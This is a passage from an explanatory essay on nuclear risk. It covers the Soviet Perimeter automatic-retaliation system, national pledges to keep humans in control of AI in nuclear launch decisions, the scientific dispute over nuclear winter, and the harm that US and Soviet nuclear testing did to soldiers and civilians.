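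The choice has other explanations. The Communist Party had always guarded its control over nuclear weapons closely, and generals seldom like equipment that could replace them. Soviet computers were also unreliable, although distrust of them is another form of the same fear. The leadership did accept losing some control over the weapons, but only in a situation where its members would probably be dead.

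### Waiting instead of firing

Yarynich believed that Perimeter made nuclear war less likely because it gave a leader a reason to wait. Without it, a leader who received a warning of incoming missiles had a few minutes to decide whether to fire. Firing at once would start a nuclear war if the warning was false, but if it was true, waiting might leave nobody to order a reply. With Perimeter, he could switch the system on and wait, because the country could still retaliate if bombs fell and would launch no missiles if none did.

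This would explain the secrecy, since the enemy doesn't need to know about a system meant to calm its own side's leaders. Secrecy also made it harder for the Americans to find a way to disable the system. But by keeping it secret, the Soviet Union gave up most of the deterrence expected under Schelling's logic and still risked a false launch.

False warnings were a real danger. In September 1983, more than a year before Perimeter went on duty, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false. At a 2026 meeting of specialists held by the Federation of American Scientists, one panellist defended delay, arguing that a slow response to a possible nuclear escalation can calm a crisis because it leaves time for diplomats to talk.

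The objection to Perimeter is that it added a way to start a war while Moscow kept the ability to launch as soon as it received a warning. In January 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated for the first time in an alert. Perimeter had been on duty for ten years by then. It may have made waiting easier for Yeltsin, but there is no good evidence that it did, and there is no public record of any leader switching it on in a crisis.

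The system's checks could also fail together. Perimeter required both a nuclear explosion and a loss of communications. A single explosion near an important command post, such as the accidental detonation of a Soviet warhead, might cause both, though the two seem very unlikely to coincide by chance in peacetime. A leader who trusted Perimeter might also take greater risks in a crisis, because he no longer feared losing the chance to retaliate.

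General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's rocket forces, said in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on duty. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president and the deputy head of the country's Security Council, told President Trump during an online quarrel to remember how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be, while joking that it did not exist. The next day Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move to "the appropriate regions". Medvedev does not command nuclear forces and revealed nothing new about the system, but he used it as a public threat, whereas the Soviet Union had kept it secret.

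### Promises to keep people in charge

The adoption of AI by armed forces has revived concern about automatic launch. Rendall and colleagues call the Dead Hand a precedent for automating launch decisions. They suggest that such automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, a description that would fit Kahn's desperate gamblers.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no government is likely to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. An AI system would have to resist an enemy's attempts to feed it false information, and there is no record of past nuclear wars to train it on. Above all, political leaders trust their own judgement and would never give up the most important decision of their lives. The article mentions a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which concerned nuclear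 decisions. The argument is strong for leaders who are alive and can be reached, but weaker for the situation that worried Soviet planners, in which the leader cannot decide. A leader who anticipates that situation might see automatic retaliation as a way to extend his authority beyond his death.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some public commitment to human control. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their wording:

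| State | Commitment |
|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" in all cases for informing and carrying out the president's decision (May 2026) |
| Russia | Human judgement plays a "decisive role", with strict oversight by the top leadership (2026) |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (with the United States, 2024) |
| Britain | Human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times (2022) |
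| France | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to a decision on use (with Britain and the United States, 2022) |
| India | Decisions about nuclear weapons stay under human control (2026) |
| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control" and urges all nuclear states to endorse it |

Israel and North Korea are missing from the list. The American defence department defines a human "in the loop" as someone who must select and authorise a target before a weapon can attack it. A human "on the loop" can stop an attack but does not have to approve it. But the nuclear states have not agreed on definitions, and as of July 2026 they were not holding talks on enforcing the principle. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) also found the national positions unclear. Russia objects to the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements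 because it has no clear legal definition, while Pakistan's commitment depends on that phrase.

Perimeter shows why the wording matters. If Yarynich described it correctly, a human crew launches the command rockets, so Russia could keep the system and still say that human judgement is decisive. The American wording is harder to satisfy because it refers to carrying out a president's decision, and in Perimeter the leader decides only to switch the system on, before anyone knows whether an attack is coming.

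The United States and China first addressed AI control of nuclear weapons together in November 2024, when President Biden and President Xi met in Lima. The White House announced that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* reported that China's official summary made the same point. Neither country had to give up much to make this promise. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that nobody had feared either country was about to hand its weapons over to AI, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

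CNAS (2026) noted in May that the US and Chinese governments had held no further discussions on AI since Trump and Xi met in October 2025. It urged Trump to reaffirm human control and to let experts from both sides discuss AI in nuclear operations. In September, the two presidents agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026).

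Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He did not mention nuclear weapons in the remarks it reports.

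Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency's account of the meeting, is vaguer. In it, Xi says the two countries should guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The account does not mention military decisions or nuclear launch. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government had explained how the agreement Bessent described would work more than a week after the meeting.

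Bessent's version is broader than the 2024 statement because it also covers conventional operations, but it does not define "major" or specify how closely a person has to be involved. The 2024 statement therefore remains the two countries' clearest written joint commitment on nuclear launch. It does not cover what should happen if the people entitled to decide are dead, the problem that led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter.

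## Nuclear winter and the attacker's own losses

Perimeter would have fired ordinary nuclear missiles, but launching enough of them might ruin the attacker's own country. Smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to make harvests fail around the world for years. This effect, called nuclear winter, could starve much of the attacker's population even if no enemy fired back.

Scientists first described nuclear winter in the early 1980s, and they still disagree about how much smoke would rise high enough to cool the climate. Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan both took the warning seriously. The warning probably strengthened Gorbachev's wish to disarm, but it is hard to find a decision that either government would have made differently without it.

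### From burning cities to failed harvests

The flash of a nuclear explosion sets fire to things kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires by breaking gas pipes and wiring. If a dense district burns at once, the fires can merge into a firestorm, a single column of hot air that sucks in wind from every side. Hiroshima had a firestorm but Nagasaki did not, probably because of Nagasaki's uneven ground, according to *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020).

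Fires that are short of oxygen produce soot. In the lower atmosphere, rain washes most of it out within weeks. In the stratosphere, which begins between about 10 and 18 kilometres up, there is almost no rain and soot can stay for years. Sunlight helps lift the soot because the dark particles absorb heat and warm the surrounding air, which rises. Smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 climbed as high as 23 kilometres and stayed in the stratosphere for more than eight months, as Ingram (2023) notes in *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control*.

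Once the soot has spread, less sunlight reaches the ground. The land cools quickly and the oceans more slowly. Less water evaporates, so less rain falls. Crops get less light, warmth and water, and frosts shorten the growing season. The hot soot also speeds up the destruction of ozone, so more ultraviolet light reaches the ground when the sky clears.

To estimate how much soot reaches the stratosphere, researchers multiply the area burned by the fuel per square metre, the share of that fuel that burns, the soot produced per kilogram burned, and the share of soot that rain doesn't wash out. Errors in these factors also multiply, so if the fuel, the soot per kilogram and the share that rain doesn't wash out are each half what a study assumes, the stratosphere receives an eighth as much soot as the study estimates. All three are uncertain, partly because the best-known firestorms burned older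 cities that contained a lot of wood, while many modern cities are mostly concrete.

### Estimates of cold and hunger

In 1983, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published the study that gave nuclear winter its name. They found that a war of several thousand megatons could cut daylight to a few per cent of normal and lower inland temperatures to between −15°C and −25°C. *Nuclear winter*, a study of what the theory meant for American and Soviet strategy, points out their most alarming result, that the long-term effects might be nearly as severe after a war of 100 megatons as after one of 5,000. But their model was a single column of air over the middle of a continent, with no ocean to supply heat.

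Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model, in which winds bring warmth from the sea and rain removes some of the smoke. Their *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* (1986) described a summer cooling closer to ten degrees, more like autumn than winter. They no longer thought an attacker would automatically be committing suicide, but warned that even this much cooling could destroy crops. Michael MacCracken, another climate modeller of the time, told Retro Report the global models showed an effect, but nothing like the one Sagan was getting.

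Research then almost stopped until the 2000s. Robock, Xia and colleagues (2023) write in *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* that when research resumed, computers could simulate the upper atmosphere over many years, and the simulated smoke lasted much longer than anyone had expected. In a simulated war between the United States and Russia that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the air, average temperatures fell by nearly 10°C after two or three years, sunlight at the ground by about 75 per cent and rainfall by about 58 per cent (Eos). Much of the Northern Hemisphere froze even in summer.

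Xia and colleagues (2022) used crop and fishery models to estimate how many people would starve after a nuclear war. They assumed that stored food had run out, that countries no longer traded food, and that people ate half of the crops normally fed to livestock. They estimated that a small war between India and Pakistan that produced 5 million tonnes of soot would starve about 255 million people by the end of the second year. An American–Russian war that produced 150 million tonnes would starve more than 5 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the study. The United States, Russia and China would each lose over 90 per cent of their populations, while Australia and Argentina could still feed themselves.

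Some of these assumptions probably make the totals too high. People might grow hardier crops or find other sources of food, and *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* recommends testing this in field trials. Other assumptions make the totals too low. The study assumes that no food goes to people who will starve anyway, and it leaves out radiation, ultraviolet light and the loss of fuel and fertiliser.

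### The dispute over the fires

The famine estimates all assume that a chosen amount of soot is already high in the air, as does more recent work such as *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026), which simulates 5 and 150 million tonnes. The most serious objection to the nuclear winter theory is that much of this soot might never rise that high.

The challenge came from Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Jon Reisner and colleagues simulated the fires themselves in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018). They took the same imaginary war that Mills and colleagues had studied in 2014, in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty bombs of about the size used on Hiroshima. Hess compares the two studies:

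| | Mills and colleagues | Reisner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Type of fire | Firestorms, as at Hiroshima | Many fires that merge without forming a firestorm |
| Soot | 5 million tonnes | About 3.7 million tonnes |
| Starting height of the soot | About 9 to 13.5 kilometres | Mostly below 9 kilometres |
| What happens to it | 60–70 per cent reaches the stratosphere within weeks | Rain removes most of it within two months |
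| Effect on climate | The coldest surface temperatures in 1,000 years | Slight cooling for up to five years |

Both groups used the same climate model. When Reisner and colleagues started it with 5 million tonnes of soot at the height Mills and colleagues had chosen, they got similar cooling. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about how fires would get soot into the stratosphere, rather than about what it does there.

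Critics led by Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, objected that Los Alamos had simulated a fire in an unrepresentative area. It modeled a suburb of Atlanta with less than a tenth of the fuel found in any of the Indian and Pakistani urban areas in the earlier studies. The simulation also covered only 40 minutes, though the fires at Hiroshima lasted for hours, and it left out the clouds that form above large fires and can carry smoke higher.

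In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019), the Los Alamos group conceded that its simulation had not produced a firestorm and that the clouds needed more research. But it argued that firestorms were unlikely in concrete cities, where collapsed buildings would smother the flames. It also reran the model with about 72 times as much fuel and got only six times as much soot, because the fire ran short of oxygen. The group added that the original study had probably exaggerated the soot at least tenfold by assuming that all the fuel turned into soot. With these two corrections, even the densest city district would produce soot at a rate equivalent to about 2 million tonnes for the whole war.

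This is a good answer to the complaint about fuel, if the model handles oxygen correctly. It is less convincing about how high the smoke rises, because a firestorm or a large cloud could lift smoke higher than it rose in any of the group's simulations.

A third study suggests that the choice of a suburb greatly affected the result. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), from Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, also simulated individual fires in a war between India and Pakistan. According to ZME Science, the simulated world cooled by 1 to 1.5°C when dense city centres burned and hardly at all when suburbs did.

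Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, to review the subject. Their report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), did no new modelling and did not choose between the two camps. It found that uncertainty builds up from one step to the next, and that some of the largest gaps in knowledge are about fires and how people would respond. It also noted that some earlier studies had assumed states would fire all their weapons, when firing about half was more likely. Its main recommendation was that different research groups run their models on the same set of wars and compare the results.

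The United Nations has appointed a panel of 21 experts to study the effects of nuclear war, its first such study since 1988. The panel will report to the General Assembly in 2027 (UNODA).

### Why a first strike might be suicidal

Self-deterrence means holding back from an attack because it would harm the attacker. Robock and Toon (2012) go further in *Self-assured destruction*, arguing that a nuclear attack by either the United States or Russia could be suicidal. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) argues that a superpower that fired its whole arsenal would destroy itself even if no one retaliated.

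A disarming strike is an attempt to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. It is tempting only because the attacker might escape retaliation, and both superpowers spent heavily on submarines and early-warning systems so that the other could never count on escaping. If smoke from the strike would starve the attacker's own people, the attacker would gain nothing by escaping retaliation. Each side could then worry less about a surprise attack and would have less reason to keep missiles ready to launch within minutes.

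The prospect of nuclear winter can deter leaders who are not sure of the science. In the earlier example, any chance of retaliation above one in eleven deterred an attacker who stood to gain 10 or lose 100. If the attacker would also lose 100 in a nuclear winter, the same threshold applies, so a leader who thinks the theory is probably wrong should still hold back if the chance that it is right seems greater than one in eleven.

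Doubt about nuclear winter is more dangerous in a crisis. Suppose the leader thinks there is an even chance that the enemy is about to strike first, which would mean a loss of 100. Waiting then has an expected loss of 50, so striking first looks better unless the chance of a nuclear winter is above about 55 per cent. Leaders are most likely to consider a disarming strike when they already expect a war, and they would then need much more confidence in the science to be restrained by it.

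The estimate of 150 million tonnes of soot also depends on the choice of targets. It assumes attacks on cities in the United States, Russia, China and several other countries, whereas a disarming strike would aim at missile silos, airfields and submarine bases. Some of these are close to cities, but many silos stand in open country with much less to burn. Robock and Toon cite estimates that smoke from a small war in South Asia would cut harvests in parts of the United States and China by about 20 per cent for four years. Losses on that scale would be a disaster for poor countries, but a rich country that normally exports grain could survive them. "Self-assured destruction" is therefore a reasonable description of a massive attack on cities, if the higher soot estimates are correct, but it is much less certain to apply to a strike on weapons alone.

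Nuclear winter also makes the threat to retaliate less credible. If a country burned the enemy's cities after an attack on its own, its survivors would have even less food. A government that believed in nuclear winter might therefore seem less likely to retaliate than one that dismissed it, so both would have a reason to sound sceptical.

### Gorbachev and Reagan

Robock and colleagues think that fear of nuclear winter helped to end the arms race and has helped to prevent nuclear war since. But that fear cannot explain why no country used a nuclear weapon in war during the 38 years after Nagasaki, when almost nobody had heard of nuclear winter. Whatever restrained leaders then may have continued to restrain them after 1983.

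The best evidence of an effect on policy comes from Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in March 1985. He said in a 2000 interview that American and Soviet models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us" to act. In 1994 he had told an interviewer that he already knew the report on nuclear winter when he took charge of the nuclear arsenal. He had scientists to explain it to him. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who had testified about nuclear winter at a US Senate forum (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists), later led a Soviet commission on missile defence.

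Gorbachev made both statements years after the event, and both flatter him. The historian Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, gives more weight to other motives. Gorbachev wanted to reform the Soviet economy and could not do so while matching American weapons. In 1986 he warned his colleagues that they would lose another round of the arms race because "we are at the limit of our capabilities". The nuclear accident at Chernobyl that April shocked the leadership far more visibly than any climate model had. Gorbachev also seems to have had a personal horror of nuclear weapons, and during a simulated attack he refused to press the button even for training.

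Robock and colleagues point out that the arms race ended before the Soviet Union collapsed, so the collapse cannot have ended it. But the economic strain began long before the collapse and could have contributed. Earlier Soviet leaders had also declared that nobody could win a nuclear war, yet they kept building missiles. A similar belief led to large concessions only under Gorbachev, who had other reasons to stop.

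After Chernobyl, Gorbachev told Richard Nixon that arming without limit was pointless, because a weaker country could explode all its nuclear devices on its own soil and slowly kill its enemy as well as itself. He was describing something close to a doomsday machine. The remark shows that he thought about nuclear weapons harming people far from the target, though he may have had fallout in mind more than smoke.

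American officials were unsure whether Soviet leaders believed in nuclear winter or were using it to embarrass the United States. The CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984) examined both possibilities, but its evidence came mostly from scientists and diplomats, who were not well placed to know what the leaders thought. Soviet citizens heard little about nuclear winter from their government. Vladimir Brodsky, a dissident who publicised it in Moscow, went on trial for "aggravated hooliganism", according to Knoblauch's (2014) review of the historian Paul Rubinson's work on the episode.

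Reagan accepted that nuclear winter was possible. In February 1985 he told the *New York Times* that a volcano in the previous century had brought snow in July, and wondered what a whole nuclear war might do. His administration still saw the theory as support for its existing plans. *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger 1985), the defence secretary's report to Congress, discussed what the findings meant for four policies the administration was already pursuing: deterrence, new strategic weapons, arms reductions and the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's proposed shield against missiles.

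This response had some logic. If nuclear war would be even worse than people had thought, deterring one became more important, and a shield that stopped the missiles would also prevent the fires. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads and start fewer fires. But Sagan had concluded from the same findings, in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983), that both sides should cut their arsenals until they were too small to cause a nuclear winter. The historian Lawrence Badash, whose work Knoblauch summarises, concluded that the theory was plausible but had little effect on policy.

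The agreements the two governments reached support Badash more than Robock. At their summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed abolishing nuclear weapons, but the talks collapsed over missile defence. The treaty they signed the next year eliminated about 2,700 missiles of shorter range but left each side with far more warheads than Sagan thought safe. Much larger cuts came after the Cold War ended, when both countries had less reason to fear each other.

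Nuclear winter had a clearer influence on countries without nuclear weapons. At three conferences in 2013 and 2014, diplomats from more than 100 countries heard about the likely famine, many of them for the first time. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. They had a strong reason to object to these weapons, since their people might starve in a war they had no part in, and most had no nuclear weapons to give up. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty.

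### What voters do with the information

Ingram, a researcher at Cambridge University, tested whether learning about nuclear winter makes people less willing to retaliate. In January 2023, Ingram had 3,000 people in Britain and the United States read a fictional news story in which Russia exploded three nuclear weapons over Ukraine. Half of them first spent a minute looking at two graphics about nuclear winter and its likely death toll.

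Support for a nuclear strike on Russia was 21 per cent among those who had not seen the graphics and just under 18 per cent among those who had. The difference is statistically significant when the two countries are combined, but not in either country alone. The drop was larger among British Conservatives and American Democrats, whose parties were then in power, though large differences often arise by chance in groups this small. The graphics also showed how many people the explosions themselves would kill, so climate may not explain all of the effect.

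Most people in both groups opposed retaliation, so the information could not have changed many minds. It was also new to most of them, as only about 3 per cent of the British and 8 per cent of the Americans said they had learned much about nuclear winter from recent media. In a real crisis they would also hear politicians and experts arguing for retaliation. Other experiments have found that vivid descriptions of the effects of nuclear weapons reduce support for using them, but that people are more willing to support an attack when the president makes the decision (World BEYOND War).

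Public opinion can influence the people who advise on such decisions. Peace Research Center Prague (2025) found in an experiment that British members of parliament and British and American government employees were more willing to endorse a nuclear first strike when the public supported it. The imagined enemy had no nuclear weapons, so there would have been time to think about voters, whereas a leader deciding whether to retaliate might have only a few minutes.

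## Nuclear testing and harm to one's own people

Countries have injured many of their own people by testing nuclear weapons. Between 1945 and 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union exploded more than 400 of them in the open air, mostly to find out how well they worked. Fallout, the radioactive dust that settles after such an explosion, fell on soldiers, ranchers, fishermen and islanders.

Officials foresaw some of this harm and tested anyway. Fear of fallout led them to delay tests until the weather improved, move some tests to the Pacific and finally test underground, but it never stopped them for long.

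### What officials knew

The first atomic test, Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021), a history by a Los Alamos historian, describes the pressure to keep to that date. President Truman was about to negotiate with Stalin at Potsdam, and General Groves, who ran the bomb project, wanted him to know whether the bomb worked. But a storm arrived that night, and rain could have washed dangerous amounts of fallout onto nearby ranches. Groves and the scientists waited an hour and a half for it to pass, even though the delay meant more people would be awake to see the secret explosion.

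Scientists had concluded that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but they knew it would produce fallout. The army kept 144 soldiers ready to evacuate residents and had a cover story prepared about exploding gas shells. Two days before the test, the project's doctors limited exposure to 75 roentgens over two weeks. A roentgen is a unit of radiation exposure, and 400 to 500 at once would kill about half of those exposed if untreated. American nuclear workers today are limited to about 5 a year.

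Three hours after the Trinity explosion, a monitor measured 20 roentgens an hour in a canyon that the team thought was uninhabited, above the evacuation threshold of 15. The next day two doctors discovered the Ratliffs, a couple with a young grandson, living about a mile away. They left the family there because the radiation had fallen by then, and one of the doctors later estimated the family's dose over six weeks at 49 roentgens. The paws of the Ratliffs' dogs became raw and bled. According to Carr, a National Cancer Institute study in 2020 found the doses too uncertain for any firm estimate of how many cancers the test caused.

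In January 1947 the Los Alamos physicist Frederick Reines considered whether the United States could safely test atomic bombs at home. In *Spread of Radioactive Contamination from a Tower-Burst Atomic Bomb* (1947), he concluded that a distance of 20 miles would protect people from almost everything except fallout. How far fallout spreads depends heavily on particle size, because a particle's falling speed increases with the square of its width. Reines calculated that very fine particles would take about 40 days to fall 20,000 feet, by which time the wind would have scattered them widely. Particles ten times as wide would fall the same distance in about ten hours, while the cloud was still concentrated and highly radioactive.

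A bomb exploded on a tower sucks up soil, which supplies the larger fallout particles. Reines called the Trinity results "a cause for alarm", citing a rough estimate of 5 to 10 roentgens over two weeks 120 miles downwind. He suggested paving the ground under the tower and vacuuming up loose dust, and wanted more research before anyone gave a reliable answer about testing in the United States. Truman designated the Nevada site on 18 December 1950 (Fehner and Gosling, 2000, *Origins of the Nevada Test Site*). The Korean War had made the Pacific seem less secure, and Nevada was much closer to the laboratories.

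In May 1953 a nuclear test in Nevada called Harry dropped heavy fallout on the small town of St George, Utah, and thousands of sheep died in the region that spring. Two years later the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made the bombs, discussed a letter from Senator Clinton Anderson. He had heard that the weather met all the safety rules on only about one day in twenty-five, and asked whether the larger tests should move to the Pacific.

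The transcript of the Atomic Energy Commission's *Meeting No. 1062* (1955) is unusually frank. Lewis Strauss, the chairman, said he had been unenthusiastic about the Nevada site since the spring of 1953. He would have sent the two largest remaining bombs to the Pacific, and said the testers "apparently always plaster" St George with fallout. Thomas Murray, another commissioner, said, "We must not let anything interfere with this series of tests -- nothing." Willard Libby, a chemist on the commission, feared that moving the tests would set the weapons programme back, and said people had to accept fallout as a fact of life.

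Although Murray supported testing, the following month he urged President Eisenhower, in *Letter From the Commissioner of the Atomic Energy Commission*, to consider negotiating a pause. He argued that the United States was far ahead in hydrogen bombs and could accept a delay. Both positions made sense if the main aim was to stay ahead of the Soviet Union.

Strauss was more reassuring in public. *Dangers from Tests*, an April 1955 report in the newspaper The Press, quotes him as saying that Americans had generally received less radiation from the Nevada tests then under way than they got from nature every few days. This may have been true of the average American, but the people of St George could learn very little from it about their own risk.

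### Soldiers at the tests

Roughly 50,000 American soldiers and marines took part in exercises at the Nevada tests between 1951 and 1957. The army expected to fight on atomic battlefields and wanted to train its men for them. It also wanted to know whether they would still obey orders after seeing a nuclear explosion, so psychologists questioned them before and after.

The Atomic Energy Commission at first kept troops about seven miles from the explosions. The armed services thought this unrealistic and gradually took over responsibility for the men's safety. By 1953 soldiers were crouching in trenches about two miles away, and a few officers volunteered to go closer. After the blast, troops often advanced towards the explosion point behind radiation monitors. Their commanders usually tried to keep to dose limits, but chose to accept some exposure for the sake of training.

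On 14 September 1954, the Soviet Union dropped a nuclear bomb of about 40 kilotons during a military exercise near Totskoye, in the southern Urals. Some 45,000 soldiers then practised breaking through an enemy's defences. The bomb exploded about 350 metres up, which reduced local fallout, but some units passed near the point directly below the explosion within hours. The men had to promise to keep silent about the exercise for decades. Outsiders have never had good records of the soldiers' radiation doses or later illnesses, so nobody can say with confidence how many the exercise harmed.

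### Castle Bravo

The United States caused its worst fallout disaster on 1 March 1954 with Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The islanders were not American citizens, but the United States was responsible for them because it administered the islands as a United Nations trust territory.

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* says that scientists predicted the Castle Bravo bomb would yield 6 to 7 megatons, but it yielded 15, more than any other American test. The usual explanation, which Brookings' *Castle Bravo* repeats, is that they misjudged the lithium fuel. About 40 per cent of it was lithium-6, which readily produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers supposedly treated the rest, lithium-7, as nearly inert, although fast neutrons can make it produce tritium too.

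This explanation is probably wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that modern calculations at Los Alamos show only a small contribution from lithium-7. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory got similar results. The explanation was plausible because scientists knew little about lithium-7 in March 1954. By July, their estimate of how readily it makes tritium had risen more than sixfold. Bates and Chadwick suspect another fault in the original calculations, perhaps in how they treated materials under extreme pressure, but say the cause may never be known.

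The unexpected yield was also not the main reason that fallout reached inhabited islands. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) point out in *Castle Bravo*, a history for the US defence department, that the designers had given 15 megatons as an upper limit for safety planning. A 7-megaton explosion later in the series produced a cloud almost as high and wide, so Bravo would have contaminated the same islands even at its expected yield.

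Strauss blamed an unexpected shift in the wind, but the task force said the important high-altitude winds had differed from the forecast by only about ten degrees. The task force's real mistake was to underestimate how much fallout would come down from the stratosphere. Scientists had tried to predict the fallout pattern by scaling up a 1.1-kiloton test in Nevada, which put the inhabited islands well outside the danger area. The Bravo device also stood on a coral reef, because scientists needed solid ground for their instruments, and the explosion lifted much of the reef into the cloud.

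The first fallout reached Rongelap, about 125 miles from the explosion, within hours. A pale powder settled on the islanders' hair and skin. On nearby Rongerik, where American servicemen ran a weather station, the radiation monitor went off its scale that afternoon. But the crew of a survey aircraft that had strayed from its route reported no contamination near the island, and urgent requests for more flights sat in a ship's radio room for about twelve hours. The evacuation of Rongelap began two days after the explosion.

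Kunkle and Ristvet give these estimates of the exposure from radiation outside the body:

| Atoll | People | Roentgens | Evacuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rongelap | 64 islanders | 130 | 3 March |
| Ailinginae | 18 islanders on a fishing trip | 80 | 3 March |
| Rongerik | 28 American servicemen | 78 | 2 March |
| Utirik | 154 islanders | 17 | 4 March |
| Ailuk | About 400 islanders | 13 | None |

Many of the Rongelap islanders felt sick, lost hair and developed skin burns. Most of those who were under ten at the time later developed thyroid disease, because they had also swallowed radioactive iodine. American doctors treated the islanders and studied them for decades, which left some feeling like experimental animals.

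Ailuk is the clearest case of a deliberate choice. Commanders knew that people there would receive several times the 3.9 roentgens normally allowed for members of the task force, and they had two ships available. They judged that the dose would not make anyone ill and left the islanders where they were. Kunkle and Ristvet, who worked for the weapons establishment, call this decision arguably wrong, though they note that moving people through heavy surf was also dangerous.

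The fallout also hit the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese tuna boat about 85 miles from the explosion and outside the official danger area. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Strauss suggested to Eisenhower's press secretary that the boat was probably a communist spy ship. The danger area was mainly meant to keep out spies and attackers, so its boundary was a poor guide to where fallout might land.

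Less than four weeks after Bravo, the task force exploded an 11-megaton bomb at Bikini. It did cancel a later test of a device that might have had an even higher yield, but Bravo's success had made that device obsolete. According to TIME's *Defensive Tests*, the 1956 tests were to be less powerful than the largest of 1954. These changes reduced the danger without giving up much that the weapons designers needed.

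### What the health studies found

Most Americans exposed to fallout from the Nevada tests received very small amounts, some of it through milk. Cows ate grass contaminated with iodine-131, which loses half its radioactivity every eight days. Children drank the fresh milk, and the iodine collected in their thyroid glands. In 1951 the Atomic Energy Commission agreed to warn Kodak about upcoming tests because fallout spoiled its film, but it gave parents no comparable advice about milk.

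In 1997 the National Cancer Institute estimated that 90 nuclear tests in Nevada had given about 160 million Americans an average thyroid dose of 2 rads. Congress had asked for the dose estimates in 1983. Young children typically received several times the average dose. The institute expected between 10,000 and 75,000 additional thyroid cancers over the lifetimes of those exposed, most of them treatable.

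The institute estimated the number of these cancers by applying the risk observed in children exposed to other kinds of radiation to the estimated doses; nobody counted the cases directly. Gilbert and colleagues (1998) examined cancer records county by county and found no link with the total dose, but a higher risk among people exposed in their first year of life. County averages are an imprecise measure of individual exposure, since neighbours drank different amounts of milk and many families moved away. Kerber and colleagues (1993) estimated individual doses for 2,473 people who had been schoolchildren in Utah, Nevada and Arizona. Thyroid tumours were more common at higher doses, though there were only 19 tumours in all.

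Concern among soldiers centred on a 1957 Nevada test called Smoky. In 1976 a veteran with leukaemia, Paul Cooper, told his doctors that he had been there, and government epidemiologists began to trace the other participants. Caldwell and colleagues (1980) found nine cases of leukaemia among 3,224 participants, compared with about 3.5 expected from national rates. An excess this large would occur by chance about one time in a hundred. But soldiers attended dozens of tests, and if researchers examined 50 groups with no extra risk, they would have about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one cluster like this. A later follow-up found ten leukaemia cases, compared with four expected, but slightly fewer cancers overall than expected.

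Larger studies have mostly not found the same pattern. In 2000 the Institute of Medicine compared about 68,000 participants in five test series with about 65,000 similar servicemen. The participants died of leukaemia at a 14 per cent higher rate, but a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance. Boice and colleagues (2022) followed about 114,000 participants in eight series for up to 65 years and found that leukaemia did not become more common as the radiation dose increased.

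British results were harder to interpret. Darby and colleagues (1988) found 22 leukaemia deaths among about 22,000 test participants and only six in a comparison group of similar size. But the participants' leukaemia death rate was close to the national average, while the comparison group's was strangely low.

These studies make a large epidemic of cancer among test veterans very unlikely, but they cannot rule out a small number of deaths. The average dose to the bone marrow in the study by Boice and colleagues was about 6 milligrays, or 0.6 rads. If this raised the risk of leukaemia by 2 per cent, and 700 of the men would have died of the disease anyway, the tests would have killed 14 more. That increase would be hard to detect, because chance alone commonly moves a total of 700 up or down by about 25. The average is also a poor guide to the risk for the few men with much higher doses, or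 for those whose film badges missed what they had inhaled.

### Why the testing continued

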